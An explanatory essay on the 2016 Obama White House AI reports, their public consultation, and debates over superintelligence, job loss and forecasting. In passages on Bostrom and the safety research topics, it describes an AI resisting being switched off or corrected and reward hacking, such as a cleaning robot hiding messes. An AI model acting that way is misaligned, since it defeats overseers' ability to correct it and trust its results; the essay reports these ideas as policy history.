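# How the Obama White House framed the risks of AI in 2016, and what changed by 2023

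## The 2016 documents and the debate they entered

In the last months of Barack Obama's presidency, the White House published three documents on artificial intelligence (AI). The National Science and Technology Council released two on 12 October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016; "the October report") and its companion, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016; "the research plan"). The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016; "the December report") followed on 20 December.

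"Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence", published in October 2016, considered whether machines might one day far exceed human intelligence and concluded that this possibility should have little impact on current policy. It gave much more space to jobs, fairness, accidents and AI's potential benefits. Legislators in the British and European Parliaments also wrote about AI that year, but weighed its dangers differently from the White House. By late 2023, President Biden had ordered companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government.

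Both the technology and the framing of its risks changed between 2016 and 2023. A document's framing consists of which risks it names, how much space it gives each, what actions it proposes for each, and what it treats as speculation. Two governments can agree on every fact about AI and still frame it differently.

### AI in 2016

The excitement about AI in 2016 came from machine learning, in which a computer derives the rules for a task statistically from examples instead of having programmers write them. Much of it was due to a branch called deep learning. A deep network consists of layers of simple units. In an image recogniser, the first layer combines raw image data into simple patterns, the next combines those into patterns of patterns, and so on, sometimes through more than 100 layers. Training adjusts the network's internal settings, often hundreds of millions of them, until its output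 matches the examples. The basic idea dated from the 1960s or earlier, but the large datasets and fast computers that made it work well were new.

The usual benchmark was ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs. The National Science and Technology Council reported that the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. The human figure is less reliable than it looks, because it came largely from one Stanford doctoral student, Andrej Karpathy, who labelled test pictures himself. But the sevenfold fall in machine error did not depend on that comparison, and its speed surprised specialists.

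In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. Go has more possible moves per turn than chess, and many researchers had regarded it as an unsolved grand challenge. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), called the win a watershed. It also repeated DeepMind's caution that AlphaGo could not "for the moment do anything besides play Go".

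That caution points to a distinction that both the American and the British documents rely on. Narrow AI means systems built for one kind of task, such as translation, image recognition or Go. General AI means a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human intelligence.

The National Science and Technology Council wrote in the research plan that nearly all progress so far had been in narrow AI, and even there it was uneven. People had to label thousands of examples before a program could recognise an object that a child might learn from a few. Researchers could also construct images that looked like random noise to a person but that a trained network would label as a particular object with high confidence. No system in 2016 could write a working program on request or hold a sensible conversation on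 any topic a user chose. Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, until June 2017.

Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and venture capital for AI start-ups quadrupled between 2013 and 2014. The council also noticed that the United States no longer published the most journal articles on deep learning, which would matter more to the next administration than to Obama's.

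### Two public debates

By 2014, newspapers were covering an argument about the risks of AI systems that did not yet exist. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the argument most fully in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine able to design better versions of itself might go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, perhaps too fast for anyone to correct mistakes along the way. Such a machine could be dangerous without being hostile, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach once the machine is switched off. A system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist people trying to fix it. In the 2016 debate, "long-term risk" meant people losing control of general AI or superintelligence, with human extinction as the extreme case.

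Famous people outside philosophy also made the argument. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two other physicists wrote in 2014 that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat.

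Researchers who built AI systems mostly stayed out of the debate until January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, brought many of them to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to meet with economists, lawyers and ethicists. The organisers kept journalists out and barred anyone from sharing a talk or statement without the speaker's permission, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The meeting produced an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Its early signatories included Hawking, Musk and Bostrom, but also the three founders of DeepMind, the president of the main professional association for AI and a research director at Microsoft, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Musk then gave the institute $10 million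 for research, according to its *January 2015 newsletter* (2015).

The letter was milder than its reputation. It asked for research on making AI do what people want, and the accompanying list of priorities began with short-term problems, starting with AI's effect on the economy. Someone who thought superintelligence was a remote prospect could sign it, and some signatories probably did think so. Still, the letter made the subject respectable. White House staff knew of the Puerto Rico conference. The National Science and Technology Council's October report cited it among attempts to forecast the field, and mentioned the fears that some "influential industry leaders" had recently voiced.

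The other debate was about software already in use, and here the White House had a longer record. In May 2014 the Obama administration had published two reports on "big data", the large-scale collection and analysis of information about people. One was a general policy review, and the other, by the president's outside council of science advisers, dealt with privacy. A third report, in May 2016, took up algorithms and civil rights, with case studies in credit, hiring, university admissions and criminal justice. The worry was that a lender or court relying on a program trained on past decisions may repeat any prejudice that shaped them, and the person it decides against may never find out why. The October report presents itself as building on these three reports, so its concern about fairness had two years of White House analysis behind it, while the White House had done no comparable work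 on superintelligence.

The debate covered jobs as well as bias. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford asked AI experts which occupations machines could feasibly take over, then extended the answers statistically to the rest of the American labour market. They estimated that 47 percent of jobs were at risk over the next decade or two. In 2016 researchers working for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, put the figure at 9 percent. The estimates differ more because of what each team counted than because the teams disagreed about what machines could do. Frey and Osborne classified whole occupations, so if bookkeeping could be automated, they counted every bookkeeper as at risk. The OECD team looked at the tasks that individual workers perform and found that most jobs include some that are hard to automate.

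The Executive Office of the President gave both figures in the December report. Two days later, the Oxford Martin School announced in *Oxford Martin School research used in White House report on artificial intelligence* (2016) that the White House had cited Frey and Osborne. The school also housed Bostrom's institute, so the two debates shared an institutional home in Oxford even though they had different audiences in Washington.

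### What the issuing bodies could do

None of the 2016 documents was a law, and none of the American ones was even an executive order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies that a later president can revoke. So their effect depended on who chose to act on them.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which ran the consultation behind the October report, is a staff office that Congress created in 1976. It advises the president, helps shape the science budget and coordinates agencies, but it cannot regulate companies. Its director also manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which federal departments agree on common goals for science. Each department acts under its own legal powers and with the money Congress gives it. The NSTC acknowledged these limits in the research plan, which set objectives for federally funded research but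 did not set any single agency's agenda or make policy on the use of AI.

Another weakness was that the council assigned the job of watching for advances towards general AI to a temporary subcommittee on machine learning. According to slides on the website of the HPC User Forum, a supercomputing group, the subcommittee's charter ran from 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017. Unless the next administration renewed the charter, the subcommittee would disband about nine months after the report came out.

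The December report had more senior sponsors. Staff from the president's economic, domestic policy and budget offices worked on it with OSTP, and the heads of the economic and domestic policy offices signed it. But it came out a month before Obama left office. Many of its proposals, such as wage insurance and wider access to early education, needed new money or legislation, and the report acknowledged that the response would fall to "the next Administration and its successors".

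The British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee is a select committee, a cross-party group of MPs who scrutinise part of the government. It can summon witnesses and papers and publish its conclusions, and by convention the government replies within about two months. It cannot change the law or force a minister to accept a recommendation. The committee began this inquiry after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses.

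The European Parliament had a stronger way to press for legislation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, holds almost all of the right to propose laws, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Parliament request a proposal through a legislative-initiative report. The request needs an absolute majority, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses, as the news service EUbusiness explained before the vote. The process began with a draft by the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux, the European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs' *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), dated 31 May 2016. The full Parliament adopted a revised text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), on 16 February 2017. The vote was 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's procedure summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*.

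| Document | Date | Issued by | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| October report | 12 October 2016 | National Science and Technology Council | Advice to agencies, industry and others |
| Research plan | 12 October 2016 | National Science and Technology Council | Shared objectives for federally funded research |
| December report | 20 December 2016 | Executive Office of the President | Proposals, many of which needed Congress |
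| Commons report | 12 October 2016 | House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | Recommendations; the government replies by convention |
| European draft | 31 May 2016 | European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs | None before a vote of the full Parliament |
| European resolution | 16 February 2017 | European Parliament | The Commission must propose a law or explain its refusal |

The Computing Community Consortium (2016), an American association of computer scientists, remarked on its blog that the research plan drew less notice than the October report, even in the week the plan came out. The plan lasted much longer than the report.

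### Telling influence from coincidence

Later policy often resembles the 2016 documents, but resemblance alone is weak evidence that they influenced it. Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, compared the American, British and European reports and thought that the three "might have been prepared independently of each other". (They date all three to October 2016, although the European draft is from May.) The reports were not entirely independent, since the Commons committee mentioned the White House workshops while its own inquiry was under way. But the British and American reports came out on the same day, so neither could have drawn on the other's finished text, and both discussed bias, opaque decisions, safety and jobs. A policy of 2019 or 2023 that names these concerns again may therefore owe nothing to Obama's staff.

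Text carried over into later documents is better evidence. The research plan can be tested this way because later administrations revised it in 2019 and 2023, so the editions can be compared to see which passages survived. But a surviving passage shows only that the drafters kept it, and drafters of government documents keep a good deal out of habit. Funding or a new agency programme would be stronger evidence.

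Officials can also carry ideas from one administration to the next, even across a change of party, without leaving a citation. Lynne Parker, who co-chaired the task force behind the research plan, went on to work on AI policy at OSTP under Donald Trump. Her career alone is weak evidence that ideas carried over, because officials change their minds and take instructions from new superiors.

Recommendations that were carried out seem to be the most direct evidence of a report's influence, but how much they show depends on how specific they were. The October report makes 23. One is that the government give priority to basic, long-term AI research, which almost any administration with a growing science budget could be said to have done. Another is that a named subcommittee report regularly to senior officials on milestones, meaning observable advances that would suggest general AI is approaching.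 It is possible to check whether the subcommittee did this, and if it did, that would be hard to attribute to chance.

Each apparent success also has other possible explanations. Competition with China gave Washington reasons to spend on AI regardless of what Obama's advisers had written, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 did more than any report to bring advanced AI to politicians' attention. Judging what the 2016 publications achieved requires estimating what governments would probably have done without them. That estimate becomes less reliable the longer after Obama's term a policy was adopted.

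## Who shaped the White House reports

Officials announced work on the October report on 3 May 2016, held public workshops from 24 May to 7 July, accepted written comments until 22 July and published it on 12 October. Outsiders had real chances to contribute, but much of the framing was in place before any of them spoke.

### The May announcement

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who was then deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, wrote the announcement of the White House's public workshops on AI, which Robohub reprinted as *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). He said that existing AI handled only narrow tasks and "isn't anything like the general, adaptable intelligence that humans exhibit". The risks he mentioned were lost jobs, safety, regulatory problems and the difficulty of controlling systems that can "behave in surprising ways", but he did not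 mention superintelligence.

Felten promised four workshops and a public report later in the year. Darrow (2016), in *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*, joked in *Fortune* that nothing shows a topic has become important like a series of White House workshops on it. Felten also announced the NSTC's new Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, which would first meet the following week. Its members were to coordinate federal work on AI and watch for technical milestones in government, industry and other countries. For the rest of Obama's term, though, Felten expected them to work mainly on using AI to improve public services. The subcommittee included twenty departments and agencies, among them the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration, and seven offices within the Executive Office of the President.

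The contrast between narrow and general AI, the attention to jobs and accidents, and the plan to watch for milestones all predate the consultation. At most, workshop speakers and commenters filled in or adjusted an outline that Felten had already published.

People worried about long-term risk were following the process from early on. In *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, published on the Future of Life Institute's website in June, Conn (2016) wrote that the federal system was "woefully unprepared" for AI and presented the subcommittee as the White House's answer. Although the institute was known for its concern about superintelligence, she opened with examples that were close to use: self-driving cars, automated diagnosis and programs that predict crime.

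### The workshops

| Date (2016) | Place | Theme | Hosts alongside OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council; University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit | Stanford University |
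| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council; New York University |

OSTP planned four workshops and held five, so accounts disagree about the number. The legal blog Inside Privacy, in *White House announces artificial intelligence workshops and working group*, listed the four that Felten had announced in May. The Palo Alto event, which OSTP and Stanford held during the Global Entrepreneurship Summit, was not among them. By September, Felten and Lyons (2016) were writing of "five events across the country", and the cover letter of the October report also counts five. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI safe, still counted four after the report came out, in *White House submissions and report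 on AI safety*.

More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person, according to the National Science and Technology Council, and more than 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. Government staff also attended separate meetings and conference sessions that the outside hosts arranged around the workshops. Researchers may well have influenced officials there too, but the October report doesn't record who said what.

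The workshop themes favoured near-term subjects. The New York organisers limited theirs to the next five to ten years and divided it into social inequality, labour, financial markets, healthcare and ethics. Only the Pittsburgh workshop focused mainly on safety, and the council drew mostly engineering advice from it. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, argued that developers should list the bad outcomes they could foresee and write specialised tests for each, because nobody could yet work out how a trained system would behave by examining its internal workings. Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of Anthropic, also spoke. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on which he was first author, describes how learning systems can cause accidents.

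Researchers at the workshops and the meetings around them also considered how a government could tell that general AI was approaching. Some said the sign would be a single system that could handle broader and less structured tasks, such as the full range of housework. Others expected one method to replace several specialised ones, or a breakthrough on a specific problem such as transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another. These answers gave the subcommittee some candidates for the milestones it had been looking for since May.

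### The request for information

The Office of Science and Technology Policy opened the written consultation on 27 June, after three of the five workshops had ended. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave respondents 25 days to submit up to 2,000 words. The contact was Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to the US chief technology officer.

The notice listed eleven topics. Seven were about using AI or speeding its development, including research gaps, training, datasets and prizes. Law and governance, safety and control, and social and economic effects had one topic each, and the last topic was open to anything else. The notice didn't mention general AI or superintelligence by name, so anyone who wanted to discuss them had to do so under "safety and control" or one of the research topics.

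The Office of Science and Technology Policy received 161 responses and released them on 6 September. They came from somewhat fewer respondents, because the published file, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), includes one student's comment twice, one company's response under two numbers with slightly different wording, and one writer's notes under three numbers. The responses range from long corporate submissions to single sentences. One member of the public asked whether officials had seen *Terminator*. Another, signing as "Concerned Truck Driver", warned that AI research would automate one of the country's most common jobs.

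Officials received a wide range of views on long-term risk from people who knew the field. Because people chose whether to respond, the file cannot show how common any opinion was.

### What respondents said about long-term risk

Nick Bostrom submitted a response for his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and an allied centre shared with Cambridge. The group wanted the government to fund technical research on safety, and recommended four topics as "shovel ready":

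- Scalable oversight means keeping a learning system on course when people can give it feedback only rarely.
- Interruptibility means removing a system's incentive to resist being switched off.
- Reward hacking occurs when a system meets its objective through an unintended shortcut, for example by causing problems so that it can earn a reward for solving them.
- Value learning means working out what users want without asking them directly, even though people do not always act rationally.

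Bostrom's group opposed any government regulation of AI based on these concerns, calling it "extremely premature and undesirable". Its members thought existing systems were far too weak to threaten society on a large scale and might remain so for decades. They also asked that the new NSTC subcommittee consult research groups already studying AI's long-term prospects.

Other respondents also asked for early research, but emphasised different problems. Andrew Critch of MIRI wrote about how scientists are trained. He argued that machine learning had advanced quickly because researchers built things and saw what happened, and that this habit would be unsafe with a superintelligent machine. He wanted them to learn a "security mindset", the practice of searching hard for ways their own systems might fail. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than a year old, wrote that systems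 would eventually need to learn their users' values, and that "public funding could help the community address the challenge early". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked for more money for a long list of research topics, arguing that companies and most university groups had little reason to study them. Huw Price of Cambridge cited the mathematician I. J. Good, who had predicted that an "ultraintelligent" machine would have an enormous effect on the economy but was unsure whether it would be good or bad.

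Google and its sister company X were interested in practical safety. X, which was developing self-driving cars and delivery drones, endorsed the list in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as "the right technical challenges for innovators to keep in mind". Google cited the same paper and asked for "rigorous engineering research". DeepMind, part of the same corporate group, wrote about health, data security, fairness and weapons but did not mention superintelligence. Yet Bostrom's response named two DeepMind founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, among the experts who shared his long-term concerns. DeepMind may have thought the subject unhelpful in a submission to government, or less urgent than the others.

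Several of the most authoritative respondents were sceptical. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the largest scholarly society in the field, wrote that "most AI researchers are skeptical" about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. It believed that successes such as AlphaGo had misled the public into thinking that machines already had general intelligence. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), said most experts agreed that superintelligence "is decades away and might never be realized". Neither society cited a survey, but Bostrom's group cited one in which most of the experts questioned expected AI to be able to do most human professions by 2050. The two sides did not directly contradict each other, because someone could accept that forecast and still doubt that machines would go on to become superintelligent.

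Despite its scepticism, the AAAI called research on safer methods urgent and asked for a new discipline of AI safety engineering. It also suggested that the government consider limiting how fast and how widely machines make decisions in some settings, so that people could keep up. In automated trading, competition had already pushed firms towards speed.

The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, had a different objection. Its analyst Ryan Hagemann argued that because nobody could quantify the risk of a runaway AI, officials should not discuss AI in alarming terms: "Fanciful doomsday scenarios belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton complained that talk of "killer robots" was drowning out more legitimate ethical concerns. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, wrote that people who fear rogue AI assume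 machines can become conscious, and so "fundamentally misunderstand what Artificial Intelligence is".

The Chamber attacked an argument that the worried researchers did not make. Nate Soares, in MIRI's main submission, rejected the idea of machines that wake up and rebel. Like Bostrom, he was concerned about advanced systems with the wrong goals, which "may pursue their programmed goals all too well". The Chamber offered no answer to this concern. Hagemann's objection was stronger, because Soares could not quantify the risk either.

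Some responses do not fit the expected pattern. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that general AI has "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", though his company had no obvious reason to be alarmed. Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan wanted compulsory licences and government oversight for the riskiest computing systems, and decision logs like the black boxes on aircraft. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin proposed that governments require openness about advanced AI and look for hidden systems by monitoring the use of electricity, chips and network capacity.

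Toyama and Hibbard were unusual in wanting new controls. Soares recommended against "broad regulatory interventions", as did Bostrom's group, the Chamber, and Engine, which represents start-ups. The leading organisations therefore disagreed much more about whether superintelligence was a serious prospect than about whether to regulate AI in 2016. Officials could side with the sceptics about superintelligence and deny the worried researchers only money and attention.

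### Who wrote the October report

The subcommittee wrote the report in the twelve weeks after comments closed, though it may have started earlier. Felten and Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, co-chaired the subcommittee, and Lyons was its executive secretary. The NSTC's Committee on Technology then reviewed the draft and "concurred with its contents". The council thanked staff from across the government without naming individual authors, so the document does not show who drafted any particular sentence.

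Felten probably did the most to set the framing. He announced the project, co-chaired the subcommittee and published the comments with Lyons, and the October text keeps the main contrast from his May announcement. He was also one of the few people involved with the technical training to judge the competing claims. Lyons handled the written consultation. Garris represented the Commerce Department, whose standards institute works on measurement and testing. The report's pages on safety give testing a prominent place, but crediting Garris for this would be a guess because so many workshop speakers asked for it.

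John Holdren, a physicist and Obama's science adviser, signed the cover letter with Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer and a former Google executive. They wrote that machines were very unlikely to match the full range of human intelligence within 20 years. In the body of the report, the council wrote that superintelligence should have little impact on current policy. It attributed this judgement to the Committee on Technology, a senior interagency body, rather than to the subcommittee.

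Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, had a more visible influence. He told the New York workshop that his biggest worry about AI was having too little of it, and the NSTC quoted that speech in arguing for more research funding. After the speech, X cited Furman on job training and research in its response to the White House consultation. So when commenters agree with the final report, it can be because they had been listening to officials.

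### Which ideas reached the text

The clearest evidence of the consultation's influence is where the council credited it. The council reported a "general consensus" among commenters that broad regulation of AI would be inadvisable, and that existing rules could be adapted where necessary. This fairly summarises the large organisations' views but omits those of Toyama and a few others. The council also credited commenters and workshop speakers for its discussion of the lack of diversity among AI researchers.

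In a footnote, the council cited DeepMind and Human Rights Watch among those who had raised concerns about lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind had asked the government to support a treaty banning such weapons when they operate without meaningful human control. Its request did not change the policy. The council called "meaningful human control" an undefined term and said that the American priority was for all weapons to comply with international humanitarian law.

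The AAAI's influence on the council's safety engineering recommendation is harder to establish. The AAAI asked the government to create and fund the discipline. The council's nineteenth recommendation was that AI and safety professionals work towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering", but it did not include the request for funding. The wording is close enough to suggest a link, but the council also described safety engineering as a common theme of the Pittsburgh workshop, which took place more than three weeks before comments closed. The AAAI had also co-hosted the Washington workshop. *The Future of AI* (Wright, 2016) reported that the other Washington host, the Computing Community Consortium, filed a response as well. Such organisations had several ways to reach the drafters, and the written comment may have mattered least.

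Other matches are looser and involve ideas that many people in Washington would have had anyway. DeepMind wanted compulsory ethics courses in computer science degrees, and the council recommended that universities make ethics, security and safety an integral part of AI teaching, which also partly met Critch's request. X and the AAAI both wanted more technical expertise inside government, and the council told agencies to hire technical experts at senior level.

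Two of Bostrom's four research topics, scalable oversight and reward hacking, appear in the October report in a long quotation from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", illustrated with a cleaning robot that hides messes instead of removing them. The council credited the workshop speakers who had discussed the paper. The report's pages on safety do not cover the other two topics, interruptibility and value learning, which are the most closely tied to fears of losing control. The council endorsed research on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed", but none of its recommendations was to fund safety research specifically. A request for research money fit better in the companion research plan.

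The council also did not take up the proposal that its subcommittee consult institutes like Bostrom's. It recommended that industry keep the government informed about progress and approaching milestones. This left the government relying for early warning on the companies building the systems, though the council noted that competition might make those companies more secretive.

The institutes did influence the report through their published research. The council cited a survey of experts, co-written by Bostrom, in which half the respondents gave general AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. It also cited a study of 95 past predictions about AI, which MIRI counts among its own papers. The study found that forecasters had usually expected general AI within about 20 years, no matter when they were writing, which gave reason to distrust estimates like those in the survey. The council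 used both sources to argue for repeated surveys and better forecasting.

The recommendations omit the AAAI's suggested limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions and its proposal for a working group to draft model laws on who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. Soares had asked for incentives to discourage developers from racing one another. The council instead recommended international collaboration on research, but it also told the government to monitor other countries' progress towards milestones, which could as easily encourage a race.

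### Obama's interview and MIRI's reaction

Obama discussed superintelligence himself in an interview with *Wired* in October 2016. He said general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He also saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence developing. He thought that if general AI took three decades or five to arrive, later generations were "going to be able to see it coming and figure it out".

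Obama's view in the interview was close to the council's, but the plan to watch for milestones cannot have come from the interview, since Felten had announced it five months earlier. Presumably Obama's staff had briefed him. Obama was also more confident than the council that there would be time to react, though his own officials had warned that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips.

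The interview is also evidence of an influence that does not appear in the consultation file. Obama said "all of us" had spoken to people like Elon Musk who were concerned about superintelligent machines. Those conversations may help explain why the October report addresses superintelligence, when neither the May announcement nor the request for information had mentioned it. But Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference had also made the subject hard to ignore, and it came up repeatedly in the responses.

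MIRI called the report "very promising" and wrote that the recommendations on general AI "strike us as reasonable", even though the report gave little weight to MIRI's main concern. MIRI quoted the passage on superintelligence at length, including the claim that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, and did not dispute it.

MIRI's approval of the report is less surprising given its submission. Soares had asked for technical research and advised against broad regulation, and the council had supported long-term research in principle and proposed no broad regulation. MIRI was also glad to see the White House discuss the subject seriously. Its approval is good evidence that people worried about superintelligence in 2016 found the report acceptable, but weaker evidence that they had changed it, because a government that ignored them entirely would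 also have declined to regulate.

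## The argument for giving superintelligence little weight in policy

The council gave its reasons for setting superintelligence aside in a passage of the October report that takes up less than a page, plus two footnotes. MIRI quoted the passage without objection.

### The reasoning, step by step

The National Science and Technology Council did not number its premises, and it stated one conclusion before giving the reasons for it. In logical order, the argument runs:

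1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. Work on the risks AI already poses, such as those to security, privacy and safety, is the best way to build capacity for handling more speculative ones.
3. Research on longer-term capabilities, and on how to manage them, covers what this work leaves out.
4. So the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears of superintelligence are justified.
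5. So those fears should have little impact on current policy and should not be its main driver.

Step 4 is the same-policies argument. Its appeal is that nobody has to estimate how likely superintelligence is, because the same policies would be right either way. The White House had just heard from Bostrom's group, which took the danger seriously, and from the AAAI, which mostly didn't. The argument let officials act without deciding who was right.

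The word "almost" matters, though, because research on managing machines far more capable than those of 2016 is worth much more if the fears are justified than if they are baseless. The council endorsed such research but did not say how much of it the government should pay for.

The conclusion also contains two claims, that superintelligence should not be "the main driver" of policy and that it should have "little impact" on it. The first was easy to make, since hardly anyone in the consultation had asked for superintelligence to be the main driver. The second is stronger, because a concern can fall well short of driving policy and still justify an office, a budget line or a reporting rule.

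The argument also covers only the near to medium term. If the fears are justified, the right policies will have to differ from ordinary ones at some point before superintelligence arrives. The council was therefore arguing for waiting, which is safe only if there is plenty of time and somebody notices when it is running out.

### How far away general AI was

Holdren and Smith wrote in their cover letter that general AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years. In the body of the report, the council cited a "current consensus of the private-sector expert community" that general AI was at least decades away, and the Committee on Technology agreed.

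The council undercut that sentence in footnote 14, where it wrote that expert opinion on the arrival date ranged from 2030 to centuries away. In 2016, 2030 was 14 years off, so at least some experts did not share the consensus view. MIRI had told the White House that there was "widespread disagreement" about timing, which fits the footnote better than the main text.

The rest of the footnote is about past over-optimism. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. Early forecasts for machine translation were also far too optimistic. The council warned against assuming that a machine that does one task well could do many others, which was sensible advice in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat a Go champion. But the council also reported that the pace of progress after 2010 had surprised experts. The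 poor record of long-range forecasts is as good a reason to doubt a confident prediction that general AI is far off as it is to doubt predictions that it is near.

The council's own evidence on timing was a survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 responded. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought such a machine would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, and the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The 29 respondents who were among the field's hundred most-cited authors gave medians of 2024, 2050 and 2070.

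The cover letter's 20-year period ends in 2036. Nobody asked the respondents about that year, but a straight line between their 10 and 50 percent dates gives a chance of about 41 percent by then, or about 28 percent for the most-cited authors. The interpolation is crude, but few people would call either figure "very unlikely".

Holdren and Smith could have defended themselves on two grounds. First, the survey used a less demanding standard than the council's definition of general AI, since a machine that can do most professions might still be unable to do the full range of human cognitive tasks. (The council ignored this difference and described the survey as being about "human-level General AI".) Second, the sample was unbalanced. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) pointed out that the survey's largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial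 general intelligence, whose participants were the most willing to reply. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that this group was committed to general AI as a research goal. Only a tenth of the Greek AI association's members replied.

The sampling objection has limited force, because the 28 percent figure comes from the most-cited authors alone. The letter and the survey imply very different odds, though they do not contradict each other outright. The council called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain" and recommended repeating such surveys. It did not explain why officials should consider general AI so much less likely than the experts it cited did.

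Later surveys gave the council's view more support, and three years after the October report many specialists were still about as cautious as the White House. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which machine-learning researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do all or almost all human tasks by 2060. This was a higher bar than before. Among a small group who had also answered an earlier survey, the date for a 50 percent chance moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change could have been due to chance.

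The council also left out the 2012–13 respondents' views on the danger. On average, they gave an 18 percent probability that high-level machine intelligence, if it arrived, would have an "extremely bad" long-run outcome (existential catastrophe, in the questionnaire's wording). The most-cited authors gave 8 percent. These numbers mattered at least as much as the dates in a passage about how much weight to give such a catastrophe.

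### Whether machines would improve themselves explosively

Footnote 15 concerns the "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that Bostrom had described. The council called it "far from certain" that this was likely or even possible, and thought it equally plausible that machine intelligence would keep rising gradually after passing the human level. The answer affects how long officials can wait, because an explosion might leave them months to react, while a gradual rise would leave them years.

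Felten argued the sceptical side at greater length in January 2018, after leaving the White House. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, published on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, he called himself a "Singularity skeptic". He treated the explosion as a claim about how fast intelligence grows. If *I* is a machine's intelligence, *t* is time and *k* is a constant, the main possibilities are:

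- If d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*, intelligence grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest. Whether that feels like an explosion depends on the interest rate.
- If d*I*/d*t* = *k* × log *I*, each gain in intelligence adds less and less to the speed of further gains. Intelligence then grows roughly like *t* × log *t*, which is barely faster than a straight line.
- If d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*², growth keeps accelerating and intelligence becomes infinite at a definite date. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and Felten knew of no reason to expect one.

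In his second Princeton CITP post, Felten used chess to argue for the logarithmic version. Over more than 30 years, the computing power behind chess programs and the performance of their algorithms both grew exponentially. Yet the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in nearly a straight line. If designing machines is like playing chess, self-improvement would yield steady progress and no explosion. Felten found this "very plausible" but wrote that nobody could know for sure.

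The chess evidence depends on how playing strength is measured. On the Elo scale, a player 100 points stronger than an opponent wins about 64 percent of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. Linear growth in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning, and it isn't obvious which of the two corresponds to "intelligence". In the comments on Felten's first post, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", disputed Felten's claim that almost nothing grows faster than exponentially over time. Christiano replied that human population once grew by 0.001 percent a year, later by 0.01 percent, and eventually by 1 percent.

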